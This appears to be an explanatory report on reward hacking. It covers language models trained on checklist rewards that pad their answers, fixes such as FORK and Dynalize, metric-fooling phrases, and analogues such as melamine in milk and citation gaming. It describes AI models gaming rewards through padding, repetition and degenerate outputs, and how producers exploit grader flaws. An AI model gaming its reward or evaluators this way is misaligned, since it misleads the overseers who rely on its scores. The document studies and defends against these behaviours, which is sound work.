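But even the stronger grader didn't prevent padding. The medical answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. When the panel judged them by the checklist, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three models judged without the checklist, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

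| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The largest gain was on checklist items for safety disclaimers, which a model can meet by adding a standard sentence. The share of these items that the answers met rose from 26 to 60 percent, but the safety rating fell slightly.

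For the same question, longer answers tended to satisfy more of the checklist items that ask for content, with a correlation of 0.53, but there was no such link for items about what to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these correlations don't prove the balance of the checklist caused the padding. Testing this would require training on checklists with a different balance.

### Adding precision to the checklist

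*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments with the same model and similar data. One increased the weights of the items about what to avoid. Another, called Universal Rubrics, added two items to every checklist, one requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and the other that every claim be correct. Neither shortened the answers much. This may be because the whole answer either passes or fails each added item, so once it has failed, more padding doesn't lower its score on that item any further.

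Their own reward, FORK, scores each sentence for necessity and correctness. It first splits the answer into sentences, leaving out greetings, headings and transitions. For each item on the checklist, a grader finds the sentences that help satisfy it, and those sentences split one point equally. If only one sentence names a suitable cough medicine, it gets the full point, but if four sentences do, each gets a quarter. A sentence can earn credit from several items.

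A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. The grader sets the threshold separately for each answer, because a question that calls for a long list may spread credit thinly for good reason. Repetition lowers the credit of the original sentence as well as the copies, so the instructions also tell the grader to keep the first sentence that makes a point and reject later repeats. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines precision P with the usual checklist score R:

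F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β at 1 this is F1, and a higher β gives more weight to recall.

Suppose a checklist has ten equal items and an answer has ten correct sentences. Five of the sentences each satisfy a different item and the others satisfy none, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The writer adds ten more sentences, one of which satisfies a sixth item. The standard checklist reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but precision falls to 6/20, or 0.3, and F1 falls to 0.4.

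Ryu and colleagues used each reward to train a model on medical questions. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers and, without seeing the checklist, compared them with the original model's answers. The lengths are almost certainly in characters, because training limited answers to 2,000 tokens.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
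| Standard checklist | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Universal Rubrics | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

Answers under the standard reward averaged 9,195 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens of English, so many of them probably hit the limit and would otherwise have been longer. In one example, the model answered a question about allergies and coughing, signed off with "Stay well!", and then began again with a fuller version of the same answer. It repeated this until it ran out of space. On a physics problem, another model trained this way found the correct result and then added a verification step that contradicted it.

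For the "overall preference" reward, a grader judges whether the new answer is better than the original model's, considering the checklist, correctness and necessity. This reward achieved nearly the same win rate as FORK without splitting answers into sentences, but the resulting answers covered less of the checklist. FORK's answers were still longer than the original model's, and GPT-5.4 rated them less concise. They won mainly on completeness and safety.

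The improvement was smaller on science questions, where the standard reward had lengthened answers much less. The win rate was 38.6 percent with the standard reward and 61.5 percent with FORK at β = 1.25.

### Averaging precision and recall

Ryu and colleagues also tried replacing F1 with the plain average of precision and recall. The average overrates very short answers. A single correct sentence that satisfies one of ten items has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its average is 0.55, higher than the ten-sentence answer's 0.5, while its F1 is only 0.18. Training with the plain average gave slightly higher precision than training with F1 (55.3 against 53.2 percent) but clearly lower recall (26.2 against 32.5 percent).

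Raising β makes it easier for a speculative sentence to increase the expected score. If each useful sentence satisfies one item, adding a sentence raises the expected score when its chance of satisfying another item exceeds F / (1 + β²). For the ten-sentence answer, that threshold is 25 percent at β = 1, 20 percent at β = 1.25 and 10 percent at β = 2.

| β | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
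| 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 |
| 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 |

Precision fell at higher values of β, as the formula predicts. At β = 1.25, the model covered as much of the checklist as it did under the standard reward, with answers less than half as long. Raising β to 2 lowered precision further without improving recall.

### Deciding which sentences are necessary

It is easier to judge whether a sentence is correct than whether an answer needs it. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared possible graders with the majority verdict of three leading models on 40 answers. The grader they chose correlated with that verdict at 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity.

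They introduced the shared credits because matching sentences to checklist items is a more definite task than judging necessity directly. When the grader judged each sentence's necessity directly, the trained model's answers averaged 4,312 characters and its win rate was 44.0 percent, compared with 68.0 percent with shared credits.

They also deleted sentences from 40 answers, starting with those each method had marked as unnecessary. With the credit method, they could delete 40 percent of the sentences with almost no loss of recall, while with direct judgements recall fell gradually from the start. But this test favours the credit method, because its credits and the recall measure come from the same checklist.

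FORK gives no credit for a sentence that helps the reader but matches nothing on the checklist, such as a useful warning that the checklist's author forgot. Such a sentence lowers precision just as filler does, whereas it has no effect on the standard reward. How much this matters depends on how complete the checklists are, and Ryu and colleagues didn't measure how many useful sentences their method rejects.

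The win rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK replaced necessity and correctness with criteria written for each question before training. Its answers averaged 6,748 characters and won 20.7 percent of comparisons with the original model. With a different judge prompt, the same variant won 88.6 percent, slightly more than the 84.8 percent for FORK with β at 1.

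## How the quality score itself becomes the target

A new prompt for the judge turned one FORK variant's answers from clear losers into clear winners, although the answers hadn't changed. A producer who learns what sways a grader can raise the quality score without improving the material, and multiplying the score by quantity increases the reward for doing so.

### A small error times a large quantity

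When the score is quantity multiplied by measured average quality, raising that average by 0.1 adds 10 points for 100 units and 1,000 points for 10,000 units. If the score were the average alone, or the sum of a quantity term and a quality term, the same increase would add the same number of points at any quantity.

Gaming a quality score often takes effort only once. After a producer discovers which phrase, additive or layout the grader overrates, it can use that trick on every unit. Suppose the discovery takes as much effort as 50 points are worth, and the trick adds 0.1 to each unit's grade. The trick is then worth finding only above 500 units, so only large producers have a reason to look for it.

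Filler and overrating also each increase the gain from the other. The table shows quantity × average quality for the stock of 100 units at grade 0.8, with and without 900 units of filler at grade 0.2.

| | Accurate grades | Every grade overstated by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original stock | 80 | 90 |
| With 900 units of filler | 260 | 360 |

The trick earns 10 points without the filler and 100 with it. Other formulas limit this growth. Under √Q × g, the trick would earn 1 point on 100 units and only 10 on 10,000. With a cap of 150 units, it could never earn more than 15.

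### Worthless material with a mark above zero

Multiplying quantity by a quality score gives worthless material no credit only if the grader scores it at exactly zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, grading errors on worthless items can only raise their scores, so the errors don't cancel out over many items.

If the grader gives one worthless item in ten a mark of 0.5 and the rest 0, the average mark is 0.05. Then 10,000 worthless items earn 500 points, compared with 80 for the original stock, and 1,600 are enough to match it. The empty reasoning steps that a process reward model scored above zero raised the total reward in the same way.

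A baseline above 0.05 makes a random batch of worthless items unprofitable. But a producer who knows which items the grader overrates can deliver only those. The table assumes the grader marks the good stock correctly.

| Baseline | Original stock | 10,000 random worthless items | 10,000 overrated worthless items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 70 | −500 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 30 | −4,500 | 0 |

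The producer has to make ten worthless items to find one that the grader overrates, which hardly matters if they take no effort to make. A baseline of 0.5 removes the gain from doing this, but it also cuts the good items' score by more than half and penalises honest material graded 0.4.

Reinforcement learning samples many answers and reinforces those with the highest rewards, so it selects overrated items even if no one intends it to. To keep filler out, a baseline therefore has to exceed the highest score that filler can get during training, which may be far above filler's average score.

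### Melamine in watered milk

Milk sellers in China found a substance that a quality test scored too highly. Dairy companies that bought milk from independent farmers and dealers tested its protein content to catch anyone who had added water, according to Economic Observer's *The Path to Poison-Free Milk* (2008). But the conventional Kjeldahl and Dumas tests measure total nitrogen. They can't distinguish nitrogen in protein from nitrogen in anything else, as *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening* explains.

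Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is 67 percent nitrogen by mass (IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010)). Laboratories estimate the protein in milk by multiplying its nitrogen by 6.38, so a gram of melamine registers as more than 4 grams of protein, which gives it a grade above 4 on a scale where pure protein is 1.

Suppose a seller has 100 kg of milk with 3 percent protein and adds 20 kg of water. The protein content falls to 2.5 percent, below the 2.95 percent minimum for raw milk in China at the time. Adding about 130 grams of melamine raises the measured protein content to the minimum. The seller can deliver 120 kg of milk instead of 100, although it still contains only 3 kg of protein.

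Here, the protein test set a minimum that milk had to meet. *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* (Zhao and Lim, 2008) reports that police arrested two brothers who had started adding melamine after failing to sell milk with too little protein. Even some honest farmers struggled to meet the minimum, which dated from 1986. Most milk in some provinces fell short of it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Lower milk standard to ward off melamine use*.

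IRGC, an organisation that studies how societies manage risks, also blames China's nutrition rules for infant formula. The country had tightened them after 13 babies died in 2004 from formula made of starch and sugar. Protein was expensive, so the stricter rules gave producers a reason to fake the protein content.

There had been warnings. Li Jie, who ran a dairy company's laboratory in northern China, told Economic Observer that farmers had earlier used urea to raise the protein reading. In 2007, pet food from China containing melamine killed at least 1,000 cats and dogs in the United States. But IRGC reports that many people in the industry thought melamine was practically harmless because feed producers had used it for years to fake protein content.

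In 2008, babies across China developed kidney stones from formula contaminated with melamine. Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009), in *The Melamine Incident*, traced the contamination mainly to collecting stations, where someone had added melamine to diluted raw milk. By December, the health ministry had counted 294,000 cases and six deaths. Babies fed Sanlu, the worst-affected brand, took in about 40 to 120 times the tolerable daily amount at the brand's median contamination level.

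Sanlu had received complaints by December 2007 and detected melamine in June 2008, but the public learned of the problem only in September. According to Zhao and Lim, the national quality regulator had exempted Sanlu from inspections because it was a designated national brand.

The authorities then began testing directly for melamine. *What Can We Learn from the 2008 Melamine Crisis in China?* (Chen, 2009) describes tests on every batch of raw milk and special inspectors at every major dairy manufacturer. The new limits were 1 mg of melamine per kilogram of infant formula and 2.5 mg per kilogram of other dairy products. Chen, who worked at China's disease control agency, writes that all dairy products had complied since 14 September 2008. But in July 2010, authorities seized 64 tonnes of milk powder and other products containing melamine (Health24, 2010). Milk powder keeps well, so some of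 it may have been made before the testing began.

In 2010 China also lowered the minimum protein content of raw milk from 2.95 to 2.8 percent. The aim, according to DairyReporter's *China reduces minimum protein levels to combat melamine* (2010), was to remove the motive for adding melamine. The change helped farmers whose unadulterated milk fell between the two minimums, but it also let sellers add more water. A seller with 100 kg of milk at 3 percent protein could add 1.7 kg of water under the old minimum and 7.1 kg under the new one, without any melamine.

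### Citing one's own papers

Researchers can raise their own quality scores more easily than milk sellers can, because they can cite their own earlier papers. Prathap's score multiplies the number of papers by the square of their average citations, so someone with 10 papers averaging 20 citations scores 4,000. Adding an eleventh paper that nobody cites lowers the score to 3,636. But if the new paper cites all ten earlier ones, the score rises to 4,009, even if nobody cites the new paper.

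Italy provides some of the best-known evidence that citation incentives change behaviour. Since the early 2010s, researchers there have needed a national qualification to become professors, and in the sciences its thresholds depend partly on citations. In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) measured the share of each country's citations that came from within that country, for Italy and the other wealthy countries of the G10, from 2000 to 2016. Italy's share rose distinctly after the reform, and they attribute this mainly to researchers citing themselves and one another more often.

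The cause of the rise is harder to establish than the rise itself. A paper with one Italian author counts as Italian wherever the other authors live, so more work with foreign colleagues could also raise the share. Baccini and colleagues thought this unlikely because Italy had a low rate of international collaboration. Researchers who publish more also have more of their own work to cite, so they may cite themselves more without intending to game anything.

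Studies of individuals address some of these doubts. *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) followed 886 Italian scientists in four disciplines. Self-citations rose most among those with the most to gain, such as assistant professors and scientists with relatively few citations. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) covered over 15,000 Italian professors. After controlling for other influences, it found that self-citation rates had risen by just under 10 percent on average, which suggests that the incentive had a moderate effect. The reform applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparable group of unaffected Italian researchers.

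### Searching for the highest score

Some of the damage from an imperfect measure is statistical. Suppose a buyer picks the item with the highest measured grade from a batch. True grades follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and grading errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06. True quality then accounts for 64 percent of the variance in measured grades. If the winner's measured grade is 0.7, its true grade averages only 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.2, or about 0.63.

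Suppose the grader also has a rare flaw, so that one item in a thousand is worthless but gets a mark of 1. The table shows the winner's average grade for batches of different sizes.

| Items in the batch | True grade without the flaw | Measured grade with the flaw | True grade with the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
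| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without the flaw, a larger batch always raises true quality, though by less than it raises the measured grade. If the grader has the flaw, true quality rises a little and then collapses as the batch grows, while the measured grade keeps rising. Checking the grader on a few hundred random items would probably miss the flaw, but a search through ten thousand will almost certainly find it.

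Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a similar rise and fall in language models. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. When they picked the best of many answers according to a small model, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

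where d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from those of the original language model, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

An imperfect score can also reward a worse answer without any random error. Suppose an answer's true value depends equally on correctness and relevance, but the score weights correctness at 0.6 and relevance at 0.4. A change that raises correctness by 0.10 and lowers relevance by 0.12 raises the score by 0.012 but lowers the true value by 0.01.

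Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* that if a learner can adopt every possible behaviour, including random mixtures, some change in behaviour will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. The only exceptions are trivial, such as two rewards that rank all behaviours identically or a reward that never varies. Training won't necessarily find the harmful change, and an imperfect proxy can be safe if the learner can choose only among a limited set of behaviours.

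### Phrases without content

Factuality metrics are programs that estimate whether a summary agrees with its source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether they could raise the scores of six such metrics without adding facts. They looked for pairs of words that were unusually common in the summaries each metric rated highest, which led them to try the phrase "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

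On four of the six metrics, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding one of the phrases to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting factual errors did. In an example the researchers picked because the increase was large, one metric's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

The most robust metric was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model that the researchers prompted to judge consistency. The phrases barely affected its scores, but it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source contained false statements, it scored a true but unsupported summary higher than a supported one in 3.1 percent of cases. It made similar errors in 0.2 percent of cases when the source was accurate.

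These metrics are all old, and Ramprasad and Wallace didn't train a model on any of them. But their method of finding the phrase resembles training on a small scale, since both start from high-scoring text and reproduce what it has in common.

### A bonus for predictable text

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reward became the target during training. Each prompt combined a request with constraints that a program could check, such as using an exact number of words. A reward for meeting these constraints does not measure whether the answer is good. In one test, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its explanation, and it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

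The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and tried to protect its answers by adding a likelihood bonus. The bonus depends on how probable the original model would have found the answer if it had seen only the request:

bonus = 0.1 × e^(average log-probability per token)

An answer earned the bonus only if it met at least one constraint. The idea was that a sensible answer should look natural to the original model, while a string of numbers should not.

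The model learned to write long, repetitive text. Average length rose from 485 tokens before training to 1,677 after, and the share of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The bonus is an average over tokens, so length alone does not raise it. But adding text that is more predictable than the average does, and repeated text is very predictable. For example, if an answer has 485 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.50, the level before training, adding 1,192 tokens that each have a probability of about 70 percent raises the average to −0.68, the level after training. The usual penalties on low-quality text can't prevent this, because the filler's measured quality is high.

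At those averages, the bonus rises only from 0.022 to 0.051, while meeting all the constraints earns 1. But GRPO usually magnifies small differences within a group, so when answers all meet the same constraints, the bonus can determine which ones training reinforces.

| Training reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
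| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |

Most of the fall in quality also occurred without the bonus, so the bonus wasn't the only cause. The bonus didn't fix the reward for constraints, and it replaced answers that were too short with answers that were too long.

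Yoon and colleagues' fix, CALIF, sets a range for an answer's likelihood. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its answer to the request alone. An answer inside the range earns a fixed bonus if it meets a constraint. An answer below the range keeps only its reward for constraints, and one above it earns nothing. Once an answer is inside the range, making it more predictable therefore earns no extra reward.

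This protected quality but gave up much of the improvement on constraints. Across five model settings, the average share of constraints met was 27 percent before training, 35 percent with CALIF and 45 percent with the reward for constraints alone. Average quality was 4.51 before training, 4.59 with CALIF and 2.96 with the reward for constraints alone. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned these quality scores, so they could contain errors.

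### Audits with a different test

A buyer who doesn't trust the usual grades can check a random sample more carefully. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.4, checking 100 random items estimates the average grade with a typical error of 0.04, whether the lot contains 10,000 items or a million. But multiplying the average by the quantity also multiplies the error, to 400 points for 10,000 items and 40,000 for a million.

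An audit can also deter gaming if the penalty is large enough. Suppose auditors check 1 percent of items, and an overrated item earns the producer 0.5 points if they miss it. The producer then has to lose about 50 points for each overrated item they catch, or gaming will still raise the producer's score on average.

An audit doesn't help if it repeats the original test. A second nitrogen measurement would have found the same false protein in the milk. If two graders each overrate a tenth of worthless items for unrelated reasons, both will overrate only about one worthless item in a hundred. If they share a weakness, they will overrate the same items. Ramprasad and Wallace's phrases fooled four metrics built by different teams, so using a different program doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

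New questions don't help either if the auditor checks the wrong property. The constraint scores in Yoon and colleagues' table come from IFBench, a separate benchmark that also checks only whether an answer meets its constraints, so training on constraints looks like a success if you consider only those scores.

Laboratories commonly test milk for a list of known contaminants. Li Jie's list had grown to 21 by 2008, but she pointed out that it could never be complete. Laboratories can instead measure several properties of milk and look for any difference from genuine milk. In *Prevalence of Milk Fraud in the Chinese Market*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured seven properties, including protein, fat, lactose and freezing point, in 52 samples they bought in the winter of 2018–19. They suspected quality or fraud problems in 12 samples, and strongly suspected that one of these contained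 added water.

Such a test has to allow for natural variation, which gives cheats some room. Yang and colleagues also prepared 339 adulterated samples to check their methods. With strict limits, one of their statistical models caught most of the watered milk. When they widened the limits to reflect the variation in ordinary milk, it caught none. (Simpler limits on each property still caught nearly all of it.)

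### Graders kept out of training

Developers can use an additional grader to monitor training without including its scores in the reward. If the reward keeps rising while these scores fall, the model is probably gaming the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues found the padding under checklists this way, using a panel of three models.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reply to patients in counselling, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They monitored it with MindEval, a separate benchmark. The reward kept rising throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 towards the end.

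Stopping at the peak would have avoided that decline, but it also gives up any further improvement and works only while the second grader remains independent. If developers compare hundreds of versions and always keep the one that grader rates highest, they begin to select for its errors too.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, is meant to let training continue. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 sampled replies, is shown which ones the reward model scores higher, and looks for habits that the reward seems to encourage. It can then add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every new reply against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled replies trigger it.

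The habits were often harmless on their own. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. In a second task, almost every short story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

The table gives the benchmark scores for both tasks, with the average towards the end of training beside the best score.

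| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, the penalties produced a higher benchmark score than stopping the other run at its best point. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But the gap at the end of training was almost the same when Kimi K3, a model from another company, was the judge (4.05 versus 3.59).

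Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They took about 15,000 pairs of replies in which only one had triggered a penalty, added them to the model's original 30,000 training samples, and retrained it to score the other reply higher. The new reward model was just under 79 percent accurate on test comparisons, about the same as the old one. When they trained a language model on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the penalties Dynalize now found were mostly different from the earlier ones. Removing the known flaws had left others that training could exploit, and the accuracy test had not revealed them.

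This is the best evidence here for updating penalties during training, but it comes from a health company's own researchers, and the counselling data and reward model are private. The method also reacts late. The "Okay" habit spread as fast as before until a penalty covered it. A trick used in one reply in a thousand would appear in a sample of 32 only about 3 percent of the time, and Dynalize requires examples from replies to at least two prompts before it adds a penalty, so it would usually miss such a trick until training had made it more common.
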